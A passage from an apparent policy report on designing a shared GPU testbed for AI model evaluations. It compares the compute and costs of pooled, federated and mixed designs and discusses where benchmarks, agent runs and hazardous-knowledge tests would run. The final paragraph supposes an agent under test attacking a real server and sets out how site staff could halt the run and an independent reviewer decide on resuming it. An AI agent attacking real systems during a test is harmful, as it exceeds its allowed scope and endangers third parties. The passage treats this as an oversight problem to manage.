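The mixed design supplies the most compute in the first two situations. Owners give up more of their time than in the central pool (30 percent instead of 25), and preemption wastes less time than in the federation because only the idle half can be preempted. When the government objects, it can withhold its idle time but must still supply its committed GPUs. That leaves a shortage of 11,616 hours, which the reserve fund could cover for $34,848. In the federation, the same objection would cost the fund about twice as much.

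The committed GPUs also weaken the developer's position. If the developer and the government both withheld their idle time but kept to their contracts, the testbed would still supply 68,544 hours. About 20,000 of these would be on the developer's machines, so the operator would need to swap them for time on other machines before testing the developer's model.

An operator could run short benchmark questions on idle machines and use committed machines for long agent attempts and studies of large models. Tests involving hazardous knowledge would stay at a single secure site. A group testing the model in Kiswahili could run the common baseline anywhere and keep control of its own questions and scoring.

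The main drawback is that the operator and the sites will sometimes disagree. A site's security staff might stop a run because they think an agent is attacking a real server, while the operator thinks the traffic belongs to the test. The site should be able to stop the run on its own machines immediately, but not keep it stopped indefinitely. An independent reviewer could decide within a day whether the run may resume, and the fund could replace the lost time if the site was wrong. With the developer excluded, a one-day stop at every site would lose 4,104 GPU-hours, worth $12,312.
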